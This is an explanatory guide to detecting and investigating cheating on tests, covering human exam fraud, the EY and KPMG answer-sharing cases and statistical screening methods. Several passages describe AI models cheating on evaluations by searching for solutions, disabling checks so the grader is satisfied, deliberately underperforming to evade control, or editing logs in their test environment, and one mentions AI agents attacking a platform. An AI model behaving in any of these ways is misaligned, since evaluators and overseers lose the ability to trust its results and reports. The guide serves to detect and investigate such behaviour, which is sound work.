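# Detecting and Investigating Cheating on Evaluations by the Parties Being Tested

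## What counts as cheating on an evaluation

Cheating on an evaluation means getting a result by means that the rules forbid or that the test's makers plainly did not intend. Students copy, teachers correct their pupils' answer sheets, companies tune products to pass an official inspection, and in 2025 and 2026 several organisations that test AI models reported that the models cheat too. An evaluation is any procedure whose result stands in for something that is hard to observe directly: a licensing exam, a laboratory measurement of a car's exhaust, or a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. The party tested is whoever the result is about or reflects on, including both a pupil and the school whose ranking rises with the pupil's score.

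### What a result lets others conclude

A driving examiner watches someone drive for half an hour. The licensing authority then lets that person drive for decades, in snow and at night, on roads the examiner never saw. A test is useful almost entirely because it lets others draw a much broader conclusion from the little that someone observed.

Testing specialists use the term validity for the support behind a conclusion drawn from a score. "Validity", the opening chapter of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by three American professional associations, defines it as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. On this definition, a test is not valid in itself. A college may read a mathematics score as a sign that an applicant will cope with its courses, while a school reads the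 same score as proof that a pupil has mastered the curriculum. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

When people cheat on a test, a score no longer reliably supports the claim it is meant to support. Suppose 200 candidates take a test, half of them competent, and 90 of the competent candidates and 10 of the others pass. An employer can rely on a pass, because 90 percent of those who pass are competent. If the answers leak to half of each group and everyone who has them passes, 95 competent candidates and 55 others pass, so only 63 percent of those who pass are competent. The employer cannot tell who had the answers, so a pass is also worth much less to the 45 competent candidates who earned it honestly.

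Cheating does not necessarily make a score wrong. A strong candidate who copies might have passed anyway, but the pass is no longer good evidence of their ability. Testing bodies therefore reserve the right to withdraw, or invalidate, a result they cannot trust, even without a finding that anyone cheated. In *Why and How ETS Questions Test Scores*, a booklet for people taking its teacher-licensing tests, ETS (2017) says that it will cancel a score if there is "substantial evidence" that the score is invalid. It deals with misconduct under a separate procedure.

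### The forms of cheating

Preknowledge means seeing live test questions or answers before the test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrity of Operator Licensing Examinations* (1998), a notice to companies that run power reactors, describes a mild attempt at it. Two applicants for operator licences, waiting in seclusion for their turn in the simulator, asked the proctor which scenario they would face. The proctor tried not to confirm anything, but answering "no" about one familiar scenario narrowed a short list of possibilities, and the exam went ahead with a new set of scenarios.

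Pupils can copy during the test, for example when one taps out answers on the desk for another. In substitution, a different person sits the exam, perhaps using the pupil's identity card. After the test, a teacher may erase pupils' answers and change them. *Testing and Data Integrity in the Administration of Statewide Student Assessment Programs* (2012), guidance from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an American body of testing specialists, also counts filling in questions that pupils left blank as cheating.

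Selective reporting can make a result misleading even when every answer is genuine. NCME gives the example of a school that fails to submit the answer sheets of pupils it expects to do poorly. A company can get a similar effect by testing its product ten times and publishing only the best run. If the score varies only by chance, with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs will on average be about three points above the true score.

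Some products and systems behave differently when they are being tested. In a famous case, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars ran the full emissions controls only when it recognised a laboratory test. Behaving differently under test can also lower a score, which matters where a high score would bring restrictions. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that AI models could underperform on purpose when prompted to, and that AISI had no evidence at that point of models doing so spontaneously.

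Three further forms of cheating are specific to AI evaluation. Two of them arise mostly with agents, AI models that work through many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. Hamin and Edelman describe both in a late 2025 article for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government centre that tests AI models. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer during the test, for instance by searching the internet for a walkthrough of the hacking puzzle it was given. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task, for instance by disabling the checks that would have exposed the fault in a program it was asked to repair. The third form, training contamination, happens before the test begins. A developer trains a model on web text that happens to include a benchmark's questions and solutions, and the model later reproduces them.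 This resembles preknowledge, except that the developer may be unaware of it and the model could not have avoided it. Many people would hesitate to call an accidental case cheating, but it makes the score just as uninformative.

Gaming, which is milder than grader gaming, means raising a score within the letter of the rules without gaining the ability the score should show. A school games an exam if it spends the spring drilling the one essay format that comes up every year, but it cheats if it drills the actual questions from the upcoming exam. Grader gaming is cheating despite its name, since no evaluator who sets a repair task means to reward switching off the checks.

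### Who does the cheating

People other than the test-taker can also cheat on a test. *Malpractice types*, UK government guidance last updated in May 2026, sorts malpractice in assessments by who commits it: the candidate, the centre's staff, or the centre as a whole. A centre is the school, college or other body that delivers the qualification. The guidance counts volunteers, exam officers and invigilators as staff, as well as teachers.

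Cheating includes acts by people other than the candidates, because they can also have a motive to cheat. A teacher whose standing depends on pupils' scores wants a good result about as much as the pupils do, and sometimes more. NCME's *Test Security for Large Scale Educational, Credentialing, and Workplace Testing* (2019) treats that conflict of interest as a threat to scores in its own right, and extends the point to firms that prepare trainees for professional certificates. A manager who must report that a whole unit passed is in a similar position. The candidates may not know about the cheating. For example, a child has done nothing wrong if a teacher corrected the child's answers after school, but the score is still false.

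When a product is tested, the company is the party being tested, but individual engineers or executives do the cheating. In AI evaluations, either the model or its developer can cheat. The model can search for the answer or disable the check during a test run. The developer can cheat before or after the run through its choice of training data, which version to submit and which scores to publish. "The model cheated" is therefore a poor description of a benchmark score that a developer inflated by training on the answers.

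### Why the word is used of AI models

In ordinary usage, cheating implies dishonesty. Gregory Cizek, who wrote the book *Cheating on Tests*, also makes dishonesty part of his definition. As Thiessen quotes it in a paper on cheating by educators, the definition begins with an attempt by deception or fraud. An evaluator who applied this definition strictly to AI models would have to settle whether a model can intend to deceive before deciding whether to trust a score.

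AI evaluators define cheating without requiring proof of the model's intent. For Hamin and Edelman, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what the evaluator wants a task to measure and how the task actually works, and solves it in a way that undermines the measurement. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, explains on a companion page that the measurement's validity depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as taking a shortcut that lies outside the task's scope or that the rules prohibit, and applies the label "without necessarily implying deceptive intent". The definitions overlap heavily, but exploiting an unforeseen loophole that no rule or scope statement mentions is plainly cheating for CAISI and arguable for AISI, which matters when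 comparing their figures.

Human testing has a precedent for setting intent aside. The NRC's *Integrity of examinations and tests* is the federal regulation for reactor operators' exams. Under this regulation, an activity compromises an exam, "regardless of intent", if it affected the fair and consistent running of the exam or would have if nobody had detected it. The regulation applies to the companies as well as the applicants.

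One fair objection to the word "cheating" is that it implies blame, and a reader who sees it in a headline will picture a scheming machine. The definitions prevent this only for people who read them. Intent also still matters. With people, it often decides the penalty. With AI models, NIST calls the willingness to violate the spirit of a user's instructions a separate and important issue, because the same behaviour could turn up in real work. But an evaluator can throw out a score without knowing how the model will behave elsewhere.

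### Four questions to keep apart

An investigation of suspected cheating has to answer four questions:

1. Did it happen?
2. Who took part?
3. How far does it extend?
4. Why did it happen?

Evidence that answers one of these questions often leaves the others open. If a classroom's answer sheets show an implausible number of wrong answers changed to right ones, that is good evidence that somebody altered them, but it doesn't show who did. A candidate who confesses to buying the test questions may not know how many others bought them. The usual mistake is to close the case once a culprit has been identified, before anyone has looked at the other classrooms or asked what made the cheating easy or attractive. To explain why the cheating happened, investigators look beyond motive for a root cause, a condition whose removal would have prevented the cheating or made it much less likely.

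The number of people who cheated on an evaluation can differ from the number who could have. Suppose sixty technicians at a power company sit the same certification exam, ten a day for six days, and someone in the training department has left the answer key in a shared folder that all sixty can open. The folder's log is complete, and it shows that one technician opened the key on the second evening. The extent of the cheating is one person, but the vulnerability covers all sixty, plus everyone who sits the exam next year if the folder stays as it is. Dismissing the technician would still leave the key open to everyone else. The open folder doesn't prove that the other fifty-nine cheated, and the log is evidence that they didn't. If the company had kept no log, the vulnerability would be just as certain, but the extent of the cheating would be unknown. Investigators are often in this position.

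The NRC considers a company to have violated the exam rule both when an applicant gains an unauthorised advantage and when a failure of control makes one possible. At one plant, clerical staff arriving on a Monday found several pages of an upcoming written exam in a photocopier tray. The notice describing the incident doesn't mention any applicant who had seen the pages, and the exam did not go ahead.

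### How sure an investigator has to be

A standard of proof is how confident a decision-maker must be before acting. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about confining a man to a psychiatric hospital, the U.S. Supreme Court described it as a way of allocating the risk of error between the two sides. The accuser should carry more of that risk when a mistaken finding would hurt the accused more.

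Reason to look is the lowest threshold, and it proves nothing. It can come from a tip or from a screening flag, which is a signal from statistics or an automated reader that a result deserves a closer look. It usually supports preserving records, asking questions and holding back a score that has not yet been released. Even this threshold should not be set too low. NCME wants statistical reports on state school tests to identify a pupil or school only where strong evidence justifies investigating further.

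"More likely than not", which lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence or the balance of probabilities, means a probability above 50%. It is the normal standard for civil disputes over money, and many employers and professional bodies use it for discipline. The Scottish Solicitors' Discipline Tribunal's *Standard of Proof* (2025) announced that professional misconduct cases against solicitors would move to this standard from the criminal one. Testing bodies also write their own standards for withdrawing scores. ETS requires "substantial evidence", to which it attaches no probability, and lets the score stand if even one member of the review panel finds the evidence insufficient.

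Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt, a standard that places almost the whole risk of error on society. Georgia's prosecutors had to meet that standard when they brought criminal charges against Atlanta educators over altered school tests. American courts also recognise an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence. The Supreme Court gives civil allegations of fraud as a typical use, because a wrong finding would damage someone's reputation. An accusation of cheating is similar to an allegation of fraud.

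If a board strips a hundred people of their licences, each on evidence that makes guilt 60 percent likely, it has met the civil standard every time and has punished about forty innocent people. Asking the same hundred to retake the exam at no charge would be a much smaller wrong. The Court doubted how much the wording of a standard of proof changes what jurors do, and noted that there were no directly relevant empirical studies.

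So the standard of proof depends on the decision, and one case can involve several decisions. In the power company's case, the open folder alone is enough to justify writing new questions. The log entry might justify withdrawing one technician's result. A criminal charge would need much more evidence, starting with proof that the technician was the person at the keyboard. Most decisions about AI evaluations need relatively little proof, since nobody loses a career when an evaluator discards a single suspect run. A public claim that a developer knowingly trained its model on the test answers needs stronger proof, because people would bear the consequences.

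## Opening an investigation

An investigation opens because somebody noticed something odd. How they noticed it affects what the investigator sees first and is likely to overlook.

### What sets an inquiry off

Many inquiries begin with a tip. In December 2014, an employee of the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) reported a software flaw that let people pass the firm's internal training exams after answering as few as one question correctly. More than 200 of EY's American audit staff exploited the flaw between 2012 and 2015, according to *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2022), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The tip therefore came about two to three years after the cheating began.

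A tip depends on someone who knows about the cheating, recognises it as cheating and is willing to report a colleague. Many EY staff who kept quiet about shared answer keys said they hadn't understood that sharing answers was cheating, or didn't want to get colleagues into trouble. A tip also covers only what the informant saw, and some informants are mistaken or have a grudge.

Odd scores or timings can prompt an investigation without anyone having to inform on a friend. A class's results may jump in a single year, or a candidate may finish a two-hour exam in ten minutes. But a strong candidate who looks up two answers will have an ordinary-looking score, and on a test that nearly everyone passes, a dishonest pass looks like any other. Someone also has to check the data for these signs. The training platforms at KPMG Netherlands, the Dutch arm of another large accounting firm, recorded when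 each person opened and finished a test. But the firm monitored only whether people had completed their courses, according to *In the Matter of Marc Hogeboom* (2024), an order by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies.

A marker may notice that two candidates made the same strange mistake in the same words. That can happen only if the same marker sees both papers, and the match doesn't show who copied from whom. The NRC's 1998 notice on reactor operators' exams describes a similar discovery about the exams themselves. A licensing exam at one plant and an audit exam at another had the same author, identical sample plans and a high percentage of identical questions. The overlap was discovered because the two training departments had a reciprocal agreement, without which probably nobody would have compared the exams.

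Other discoveries happen by chance. Clerical staff at one plant found questions from another plant's exam in their fax equipment. The other plant was in a different NRC region, and a team of contractors spread over three plant sites had written the exam. At another plant, a script for a practical test came out of an office printer outside the exam preparation area. Custodial staff there also found the preparation room unlocked, with the key to the exam cabinet within reach. The NRC classed all of these as potential compromises, and its notice doesn't identify any applicant who used the material. Chance can also expose deliberate cheating. At Malmstrom Air Force Base, investigators in a drugs case came across shared exam answers. But chance discoveries are more likely when people are careless, and they don't show how much cheating went unnoticed.

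News of cheating at a similar organisation is also a reason to investigate, though it is easy to ignore. KPMG Netherlands learned in June 2019 that its American sister firm had settled a case over answer sharing. By June 2020 it knew that hundreds of people at an Indian support centre, some of whom worked on its audits, had also shared answers, and that the sharing had spread to KPMG's British firm. The PCAOB found that KPMG Netherlands took virtually no steps to check its own staff until a whistleblower came forward in July 2022.

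Each kind of trigger can miss cheating that another would reveal, so an investigator should quickly try a second kind. A tip about one exam is a good reason to check the scores on the others, and an odd set of scores is a good reason to give people a confidential way to talk.

### What to secure before warning anyone

People who learn that an investigation is coming can delete messages, agree on a story or alter files. Accounting Today's *PCAOB sanctions firm for deceiving inspection staff* reports that personnel at Raines & Fischer, an American audit firm, improperly created and modified working papers in anticipation of inspections in 2020 and 2022. Their methods of hiding the changes included resetting computer clocks and printing documents to PDF.

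For a paper exam, the investigator should collect the original answer sheets, because faint erasures may not survive photocopying. The seating plan matters because the explanation for two nearly identical papers depends on whether the candidates sat side by side or in different towns. Drafts and rough work can show whether a candidate worked an answer out. Door logs, file-access logs and the list of people with authorised access show who could have seen the questions, though someone not on the list may also have got in. The NRC describes an instructor who had not joined the exam's security agreement but got into the simulator while staff were checking the exam scenarios. He spent about five minutes in the control booth, despite locked doors and a sign forbidding entry.

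Messages are often the best evidence of answer sharing, and the easiest to destroy. At KPMG Netherlands, people mostly shared answers by email, attaching documents or pictures of the tests. But some took tests together in the same room, which leaves no email, so a count of incriminating messages gives only a minimum for the amount of sharing. Calendars and login times may help reveal the rest.

The most important record of an AI evaluation is the complete transcript of every run, including the model's tool calls, their outputs and, where the evaluator has it, the model's reasoning. The evaluator should keep failed and abandoned runs too, because nobody can calculate how often the model cheated without them. Rerunning the test may not reproduce the behaviour, because a model's output is usually partly random and the company may have updated the model without changing the product name. The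 evaluator should therefore record the exact model version and settings, every prompt and instruction, and the files and internet access available to the model. It should also copy the scorer's code before anyone fixes a loophole in it, because it may otherwise be impossible to establish later whether the model exploited that loophole.

Chain of custody is a continuous record of who held each piece of evidence, when they received it and what they did with it. It lets a decision-maker rule out the possibility that somebody swapped or altered an answer sheet between the exam hall and the hearing. For digital files, investigators can also record a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one character does. If they deposit the hash with an outsider on the first day, they can later show that the file hasn't changed since then, though not that it was genuine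 to begin with.

Logs should be kept where the party being tested cannot alter them. A custody record does not help if a suspect edited the log before the record began. A company that controls both a computer and its clock can backdate a document. An AI agent with a command line may be able to edit files in its test environment, including any log the evaluator keeps there. It is safer to send each entry, as it is created, to a separate machine that the party being tested cannot write to. An honest party can also use this independent copy to disprove an accusation of tampering.

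### Who should lead

An organisation that investigates itself can be harmed by what it finds. Evidence of widespread cheating can bring fines and drive away clients, and managers may have to explain why they missed it or admit that they took part. They can badly weaken the investigation without lying, for example by choosing a narrow question or stopping as soon as they find a culprit. Atlanta needed outside investigators after the first inquiries into cheating in its schools failed.

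The reasons for letting the organisation investigate itself anyway are mostly practical. Insiders can start the same day, already have access to the mailboxes, and know which exam rooms are unsupervised. An outsider may spend weeks getting passwords. An AI developer may be the only party with the training data and full logs of its own model. Two big accounting cases show what can happen when the tested party runs the investigation.

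#### Ernst & Young

On June 19, 2019, the SEC asked EY whether it had received any complaints about testing in its training programmes or professional education courses. The same day, an EY employee told a manager that someone in the audit group had emailed the employee the answers to an ethics exam for US certified public accountants (CPAs).

EY's June 20 reply to the SEC described five earlier matters, none involving potentially ongoing misconduct by current employees, and left out the new tip. The senior EY lawyers who had reviewed the reply knew about the tip by June 21 at the latest, but EY never corrected the reply.

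Meanwhile, EY's own investigation was finding a great deal of cheating. The SEC found that 49 audit professionals sent or received answer keys to CPA ethics exams between 2017 and 2021, and that hundreds of others cheated on continuing education courses, including ethics courses. Ninety-one people asked for, used or shared answer keys after EY's US chair wrote to all staff on June 19 warning them not to.

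EY's senior management discussed the investigation in October 2019. The firm then decided to inform the PCAOB, but waited four more months until it had a clearer idea of the extent of the cheating and a credible plan to deal with it. The SEC learned of the cheating from the PCAOB in March 2020, almost nine months after making its request. EY admitted the facts and agreed to pay $100 million, which the SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022) describes as the largest penalty the agency had ever imposed on an audit firm.

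The SEC nevertheless credited EY with a "robust investigation" of the underlying cheating. The SEC relied partly on information from EY, so its praise is weaker evidence than an outsider's recount would be. Still, EY seems to have been fairly good at finding staff who cheated, though it was very bad at telling the regulator about them.

#### KPMG Netherlands

KPMG Netherlands did worse on both counts. From 2017 to 2022, hundreds of its professionals shared questions or answers for mandatory training tests on subjects such as US auditing standards, ethics and independence. In March 2022 the firm told the PCAOB and the Dutch regulator that "no investigation has been performed" because there were no indications of answer sharing, but it had taken no steps to look for any. In June it said again that there were no indications.

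Members of the two boards that were sent the March reply for approval knew it was inaccurate. Marc Hogeboom, the head of the firm's audit practice, had got subordinates to sit with him and help him during online tests. A staff member had sat beside the chairman of the supervisory board for two tests and finished one of them when the chairman left for a meeting.

After the whistleblower's report in July 2022, the firm started an internal investigation, which the PCAOB considered too limited. Both boards were partly responsible for overseeing it. The firm then assured the PCAOB three more times that it had known of no indications before July. In November, Hogeboom joined a video call to tell the regulators how seriously the firm was taking the matter. In December, he gave the chief executive a partly false account of one incident, which she didn't check. The regulators learned of his own cheating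 only after a second whistleblower mentioned it in June 2023, more than 15 months into the PCAOB's investigation.

The firm agreed to pay $25 million, the largest fine the PCAOB (2024) had ever imposed. Hogeboom received a $150,000 penalty and a permanent bar from working for PCAOB-registered firms. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings, so this account is less well supported than the one that EY admitted. Their failure to contest it in public is also only weak evidence that it is true, because until July 2026 enforcement staff routinely supported settlements only if the parties promised not to deny the findings. The PCAOB (2026) then announced that it was dropping this practice.

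#### Later cases, and a workable division of labour

In June 2025 the PCAOB (2025) fined the Dutch arms of Deloitte and PwC $3 million each and EY's Dutch arm $2.5 million, again over answer sharing by hundreds of people at each firm. It said the fines would have been significantly larger without the firms' "extraordinary cooperation". The Dutch regulator, the Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), later fined two smaller firms that had investigated themselves. Forvis Mazars, whose inquiry found almost 100 people involved, was fined €446,000 in October 2025, according to the AFM. The AFM fined BDO €765,000 in December, concluding its exam-fraud investigations at the Dutch firms that audit public-interest entities. PCAOB enforcement has since been sparse. Ho (2026), in *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January*, reports that an order of July 21, 2026, which concerned deficient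 audits rather than exams, was the first on the board's website since January 13.

These cases suggest that a firm can count the cheats among its ordinary staff reasonably well, at least when a regulator is watching and offers a smaller fine for cooperation. But the sample is biased, because it would leave out any firm that investigated itself and hid the result.

A sensible division is for insiders to fetch the records and explain how things work, while someone independent decides what to examine, holds the evidence and signs the report. Investigators can still be independent of whoever pays them if the payer can't fire them. When the SEC made EY hire consultants to review its policies and its misleading reply, EY had to pay them but could not dismiss them without SEC staff's written approval. The consultants also could not have any other professional relationship with EY during the work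 or for two years afterwards. One gap was that the SEC had no right to see the findings of the consultant who examined the misleading reply.

All this would be excessive for two pupils who may have copied answers in a class quiz, and a teacher from another class can investigate. An AI developer has more reason to bring in outsiders after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, METR and Redwood Research published reports alongside OpenAI's own.

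### Writing a scope that can widen

The scope is the written statement of what an investigation will examine. It is better to start with the method of cheating and leave the list of suspects open. In the earlier example of the power company with an answer key in a shared folder, a good scope would be "who obtained or passed on the answers, by any route, since the key was first in the folder". If the scope were only "whether the technician who opened the key on the second evening cheated", an investigator could answer that question and never learn that a colleague had printed the key for six others.

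The scope should also state in advance which findings would widen the investigation, so that investigators don't have to negotiate every extension with people who would prefer to stop. Evidence involving a second office, a second exam or a more senior person could each be enough. EY's inquiry began with a tip about one emailed answer key, and the firm broadened it after finding cheating in multiple offices and on a range of courses. The independent lead should decide when to widen the investigation, and also needs access to the records of the people overseeing it. At KPMG Netherlands, those records might have included the board members' own tests.

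An inquiry that keeps expanding will never finish, and searching everyone's email without specific grounds for suspicion is unfair to the people who did nothing wrong. One remedy is to widen the inquiry in steps. The investigator checks a sample from neighbouring offices or exams and continues if they find more cheating. If they don't, they record why the inquiry stopped there.

The organisation's statements to outsiders also need to leave room for revision. "We received a tip about one exam yesterday and have not yet checked the others" commits the organisation to very little and would still be true a month later. "We have no indication of cheating" is informative only if somebody has looked for cheating.

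### The first days

1. Write down what set the inquiry off, who noticed it and when, and what that kind of trigger tends to miss.
2. Stop automatic deletion, copy the records and start the custody log before warning anyone involved.
3. For an AI evaluation, save every transcript, the model version, the prompts and the scorer's code before anyone reruns or repairs the test.
4. Hold back unreleased results and replace any upcoming questions that may have leaked.
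5. Choose a lead who did not take or run the test and does not gain from its result, and apply the same check to whoever oversees the lead.
6. Write the scope around the method of cheating, with the conditions for widening it and for stopping.
7. Tell the regulator or other users of the result what is known and what nobody has checked yet, and make one named person responsible for correcting that statement.

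## Screening people's test results

Once an investigator has secured the answer sheets, an analyst can check them for signs of cheating by modeling how honest candidates answer the test and flagging results that fit the model badly. The method's false-positive rate is the share of honest results it flags, and its detection rate is the share of dishonest results it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both rates, so flagging fewer honest candidates means missing more cheats.

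### Erasures and sudden gains

A pupil who erases one pencilled answer and marks another usually leaves a smudge that a scanner can detect. In an erasure analysis, software counts these changes and records which ones replaced a wrong answer with the right one. A teacher who corrects a stack of answer sheets after school produces many wrong-to-right changes, but such changes also have innocent causes. A pupil who skips question 12 and fills in the next ten answers one row too high has to move all ten. A teacher who tells the class to spend the last five minutes checking their answers will raise everyone's count.

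The Governor's Office of Student Achievement's *Statewide Analysis* (2010) describes how Georgia screened its spring 2009 tests in reading, English and mathematics for grades 1 to 8. The state's testing contractor, CTB/McGraw-Hill, compared each class with the state average for the same grade and subject. It flagged the class if the average number of wrong-to-right changes per pupil exceeded

μ + 3σ/√n

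Here μ is the state average per pupil, σ is the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual pupils differ) and n is the number of pupils in the class. In first-grade reading, μ was 1.08 and σ was 1.49. A class of 20 therefore needed an average above 1.08 + 3 × 1.49/√20, or about 2.08 changes per pupil. A class of 10 needed about 2.49, because a small class is more likely to reach a high average by chance.

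Large deviations from the state average are much less likely for a class than for a single student, because the standard deviation of a class average is the standard deviation for individual students divided by √n, where n is the class size. At least one first-grader in ten made three or more wrong-to-right changes in reading, so three on a single answer sheet mean very little. For a class of 20 to average three, it would need many students who made a lot of changes and hardly any who made few. The averages of randomly chosen classes of 20 have a standard deviation of 1.49/√20, or about 0.33, so an average of three is almost six standard deviations above the state average.

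If honest classes were random samples of the state's pupils, about one in 740 would score more than three standard deviations above the average. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the analysis covered 152,986 classrooms in 1,857 schools, so it must have counted most classes once for each subject. Chance would then produce roughly 200 flags. The contractor flagged about 4 percent of classrooms on average, roughly thirty times the share expected by chance.

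The share of flagged classes that cheated may be lower than twenty-nine out of thirty, because pupils in one class are not a random sample of Georgia's pupils. They share a teacher and often a level of ability, and they may all have heard the same advice about checking their work. Erasure counts are also lopsided, with many pupils at zero and a few above twenty, so the normal curve understates how often a small class gets a high average. The contractor acknowledged that the curve was only approximate for small classes and that a flag could have explanations other than cheating.

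The same caution applies to the odds that investigators sometimes quote. Bowers, Wilson and Hyde, whom Georgia's governor appointed to investigate cheating in the Dougherty County schools, put the chance of a result seven standard deviations from the average at one in 390 billion. That figure assumes that only random sampling is at work, so it is not the probability that the class was honest. Still, one class at the county's West Town Elementary School was 36.9 standard deviations above the state average for wrong-to-right changes. In a first-grade reading class of 20, that would mean more than 13 such changes per pupil, which advice to check answers could not plausibly explain. The share of the school's classrooms that were flagged fell from 77.2 percent in 2009 to 3.7 percent in 2010.

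Scanner mistakes were a less serious worry. CTB/McGraw-Hill had raters look at 19,487 answer sheets from 17 schools, and the raters confirmed over 96 percent of the changes the scanner had recorded. Bowers and colleagues found more erasures by hand than the computer had, and they attributed the difference to the scanner's calibration, which left out some lighter marks.

Georgia used the flags to decide where to look. It placed a school in its "severe concern" category if at least 25 percent of its classrooms were flagged, which was true of 4 percent of schools. Those schools got state monitors at the next test, and their districts had to investigate. Investigators in Dougherty County, like those in Atlanta, then used the flags to choose whom to interview first, since the flags did not show who had made the erasures. The Dougherty investigators found 49 educators responsible for misconduct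 or neglect of duty over the 2009 test. They believed that many more had taken part but could not identify them all.

The state later adopted stricter thresholds for grades 3 to 8. The Governor's Office of Student Achievement opened a desk audit of a school if at least 5 percent of its classrooms were four standard deviations above the average, or if a single classroom reached seven.

An unusual jump in scores can also suggest cheating at a school. The Governor's Office of Student Achievement's *Comprehensive Audit Report for the SBOE* (2009), written for the State Board of Education, examined fifth-graders who had retaken a state test in 2008. Across Georgia, they gained an average of 16.4 points over their spring scores. At four schools, the average gain was between 41.2 and 75.7 points. Pupils who retake a test after a bad day tend to improve anyway, but the state average already includes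 that effect. An outstanding summer school could still have explained the larger gains, so the Office also looked at erasures, details of the summer programmes and the pupils' sixth-grade mathematics results, where any real learning should still have been partly visible.

### Copying between two candidates

An answer-copying index measures whether two candidates gave the same answers more often than they would have by working alone. One widely studied index is ω (omega), which the psychometrician James Wollack introduced in 1997:

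ω = (observed matches − expected matches) / standard deviation

*A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2014) explains how to calculate the expected number of matches between two people's answers, and its standard deviation. The analyst treats the suspected source's answers as fixed. For each question i, a statistical model gives πᵢ, the probability that the suspected copier would have picked the source's answer without copying. The expected number of matches is the sum of the πᵢ, and the standard deviation is the square root of the sum of πᵢ(1 − πᵢ).

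Most of the difficulty is in estimating πᵢ. For a candidate of ability θ, the model behind ω gives option v of a question the probability

exp(ξᵥ + λᵥθ) / Σₕ exp(ξₕ + λₕθ)

where the sum runs over all the options. The number ξᵥ reflects how popular the option is in general, and λᵥ reflects how its appeal changes with ability. A tempting wrong answer can thus be likely for a weak candidate and unlikely for a strong one.

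Suppose an invigilator suspects that Ben copied from Ana in an exam with 50 questions. On 30 of them, the model gives Ben a 60 percent chance of choosing Ana's answer on his own. On the other 20, the chance is 30 percent, because the questions were hard or Ana chose an unpopular wrong option. The expected number of matches is 30 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.3 = 24. The variance is 30 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 11.4, so the standard deviation is about 3.38. If Ben and Ana gave the same answer 38 times, that is 14 more than expected, and ω is 14 divided by 3.38, or about 4.1. Under the normal approximation, two people working independently would get a value at least that high about once in 60,000 comparisons.

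Shared mistakes raise ω much more than shared correct answers. If Ana answered a question correctly and Ben had a 90 percent chance of doing the same, a match puts him only 0.1 above the expected number of matches. If they both chose a wrong option that he had a 10 percent chance of choosing, the match puts him 0.9 above it. Two excellent candidates with almost identical papers may therefore have an unremarkable ω.

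The most common innocent explanation for matching answers is that the two people learned the same things in the same way. If a teacher explained a formula wrongly, pupils who never looked at each other's papers will make the same error. Friends who revise together may share several misconceptions. The model's predictions of how a particular candidate answers can also be wrong, which makes the expected number of matches wrong too.

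Romero and colleagues measured the false-positive rates of indices that detect copying, using data from twelve national exams that Colombian fifth- and ninth-graders took in 2009. They drew 100,000 pairs of pupils who had sat the exam in different rooms and so could not have copied from each other. With a threshold meant to flag one honest pair in 1,000, their preferred version of the ω index flagged between 0.52 and 1.07 per 1,000, depending on the exam. Some other indices flagged more than two. They then simulated copying by transferring answers from one pupil to the other. The same version of ω detected more of this copying than any other index that kept to the intended false-positive rate.

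The test is good for chance matches but less informative about classmates, since pupils in different rooms will usually have had different teachers. The false-positive rate could well be higher for two pupils who have spent a year in the same class. In the real exam rooms, the researchers generally found fewer flags where government staff supervised than where schools supervised their own pupils, as one would expect if ω detects copying. They warned that schools did not appear to have been assigned to supervisors entirely at random.

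Romero and colleagues proved that, if the true probabilities are known, flagging the pairs with the most matches gives the highest possible detection rate for any given false-positive rate. Their proof covers only methods that use the number of matches, so it leaves open whether an analyst could do better by also using the position of the matches, such as a long unbroken run. Research on ω continues, and *Weighted Answer Similarity Analysis* (2025) builds on it.

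#### Comparing every pair in the room

In Ben's case, the invigilator named the pair before anybody analysed the answers. Often nobody has a suspect, so the analyst compares every candidate with every other. In a room of 30, each candidate could have copied from any of 29 others, which makes 870 comparisons. If each comparison has a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, a room where nobody copied will produce 0.87 false flags on average. If the comparisons were independent, about 58 percent of such rooms would have at least one false flag.

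The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. For the room of 30, the threshold falls from one in 1,000 to one in 870,000. Ben would then need 40 matches to be flagged instead of 35, so his 38 would no longer be enough. The same two papers are judged differently because a one-in-60,000 coincidence is striking between two people an invigilator was already watching, but much less so when it is the most extreme of 870 comparisons. An analyst who searches a thousand such rooms should expect about fifteen honest pairs at least as similar as Ben and Ana.

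The Bonferroni correction misses a lot of copying, so Romero and colleagues used a less strict one by the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg. The analyst sorts the m comparisons from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability of at least that many matches if the pair worked independently. The analyst then compares the first p-value with 1/m of a chosen limit, the second with 2/m of it, and so on, and flags the last pair whose p-value is below its threshold, along with every pair before it. On average, this keeps the proportion of flags that are false below the chosen limit, provided that the comparisons between honest people are independent. In an exam room they are not fully independent, because each person appears in many pairs.

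Colombia's testing institute avoids accusing individuals based on such an index. When the analysis flags more than 60 percent of the students in a room, the institute makes the whole room retake the exam under stricter supervision.

### Odd answers and odd timings

Person-fit analysis checks a single candidate's answers for an implausible mix of right and wrong, so it can flag someone who bought the questions beforehand even if no neighbour has a matching paper. Most people get the easy questions right and miss some of the hard ones. Somebody who memorised answers to a few hard questions may get those right and miss easier ones.

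Many honest people may also get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. A nurse who trained abroad may know an advanced topic well but stumble over a basic question about local paperwork. Other candidates make careless mistakes early on because they are nervous. Qian (2016) writes that looking for weak candidates who answer too many hard questions correctly usually detects few cheats and raises many false alarms, and that testing bodies cannot use this method in live exams. Qian suggests adding response times, which a computer-based exam records for every question.

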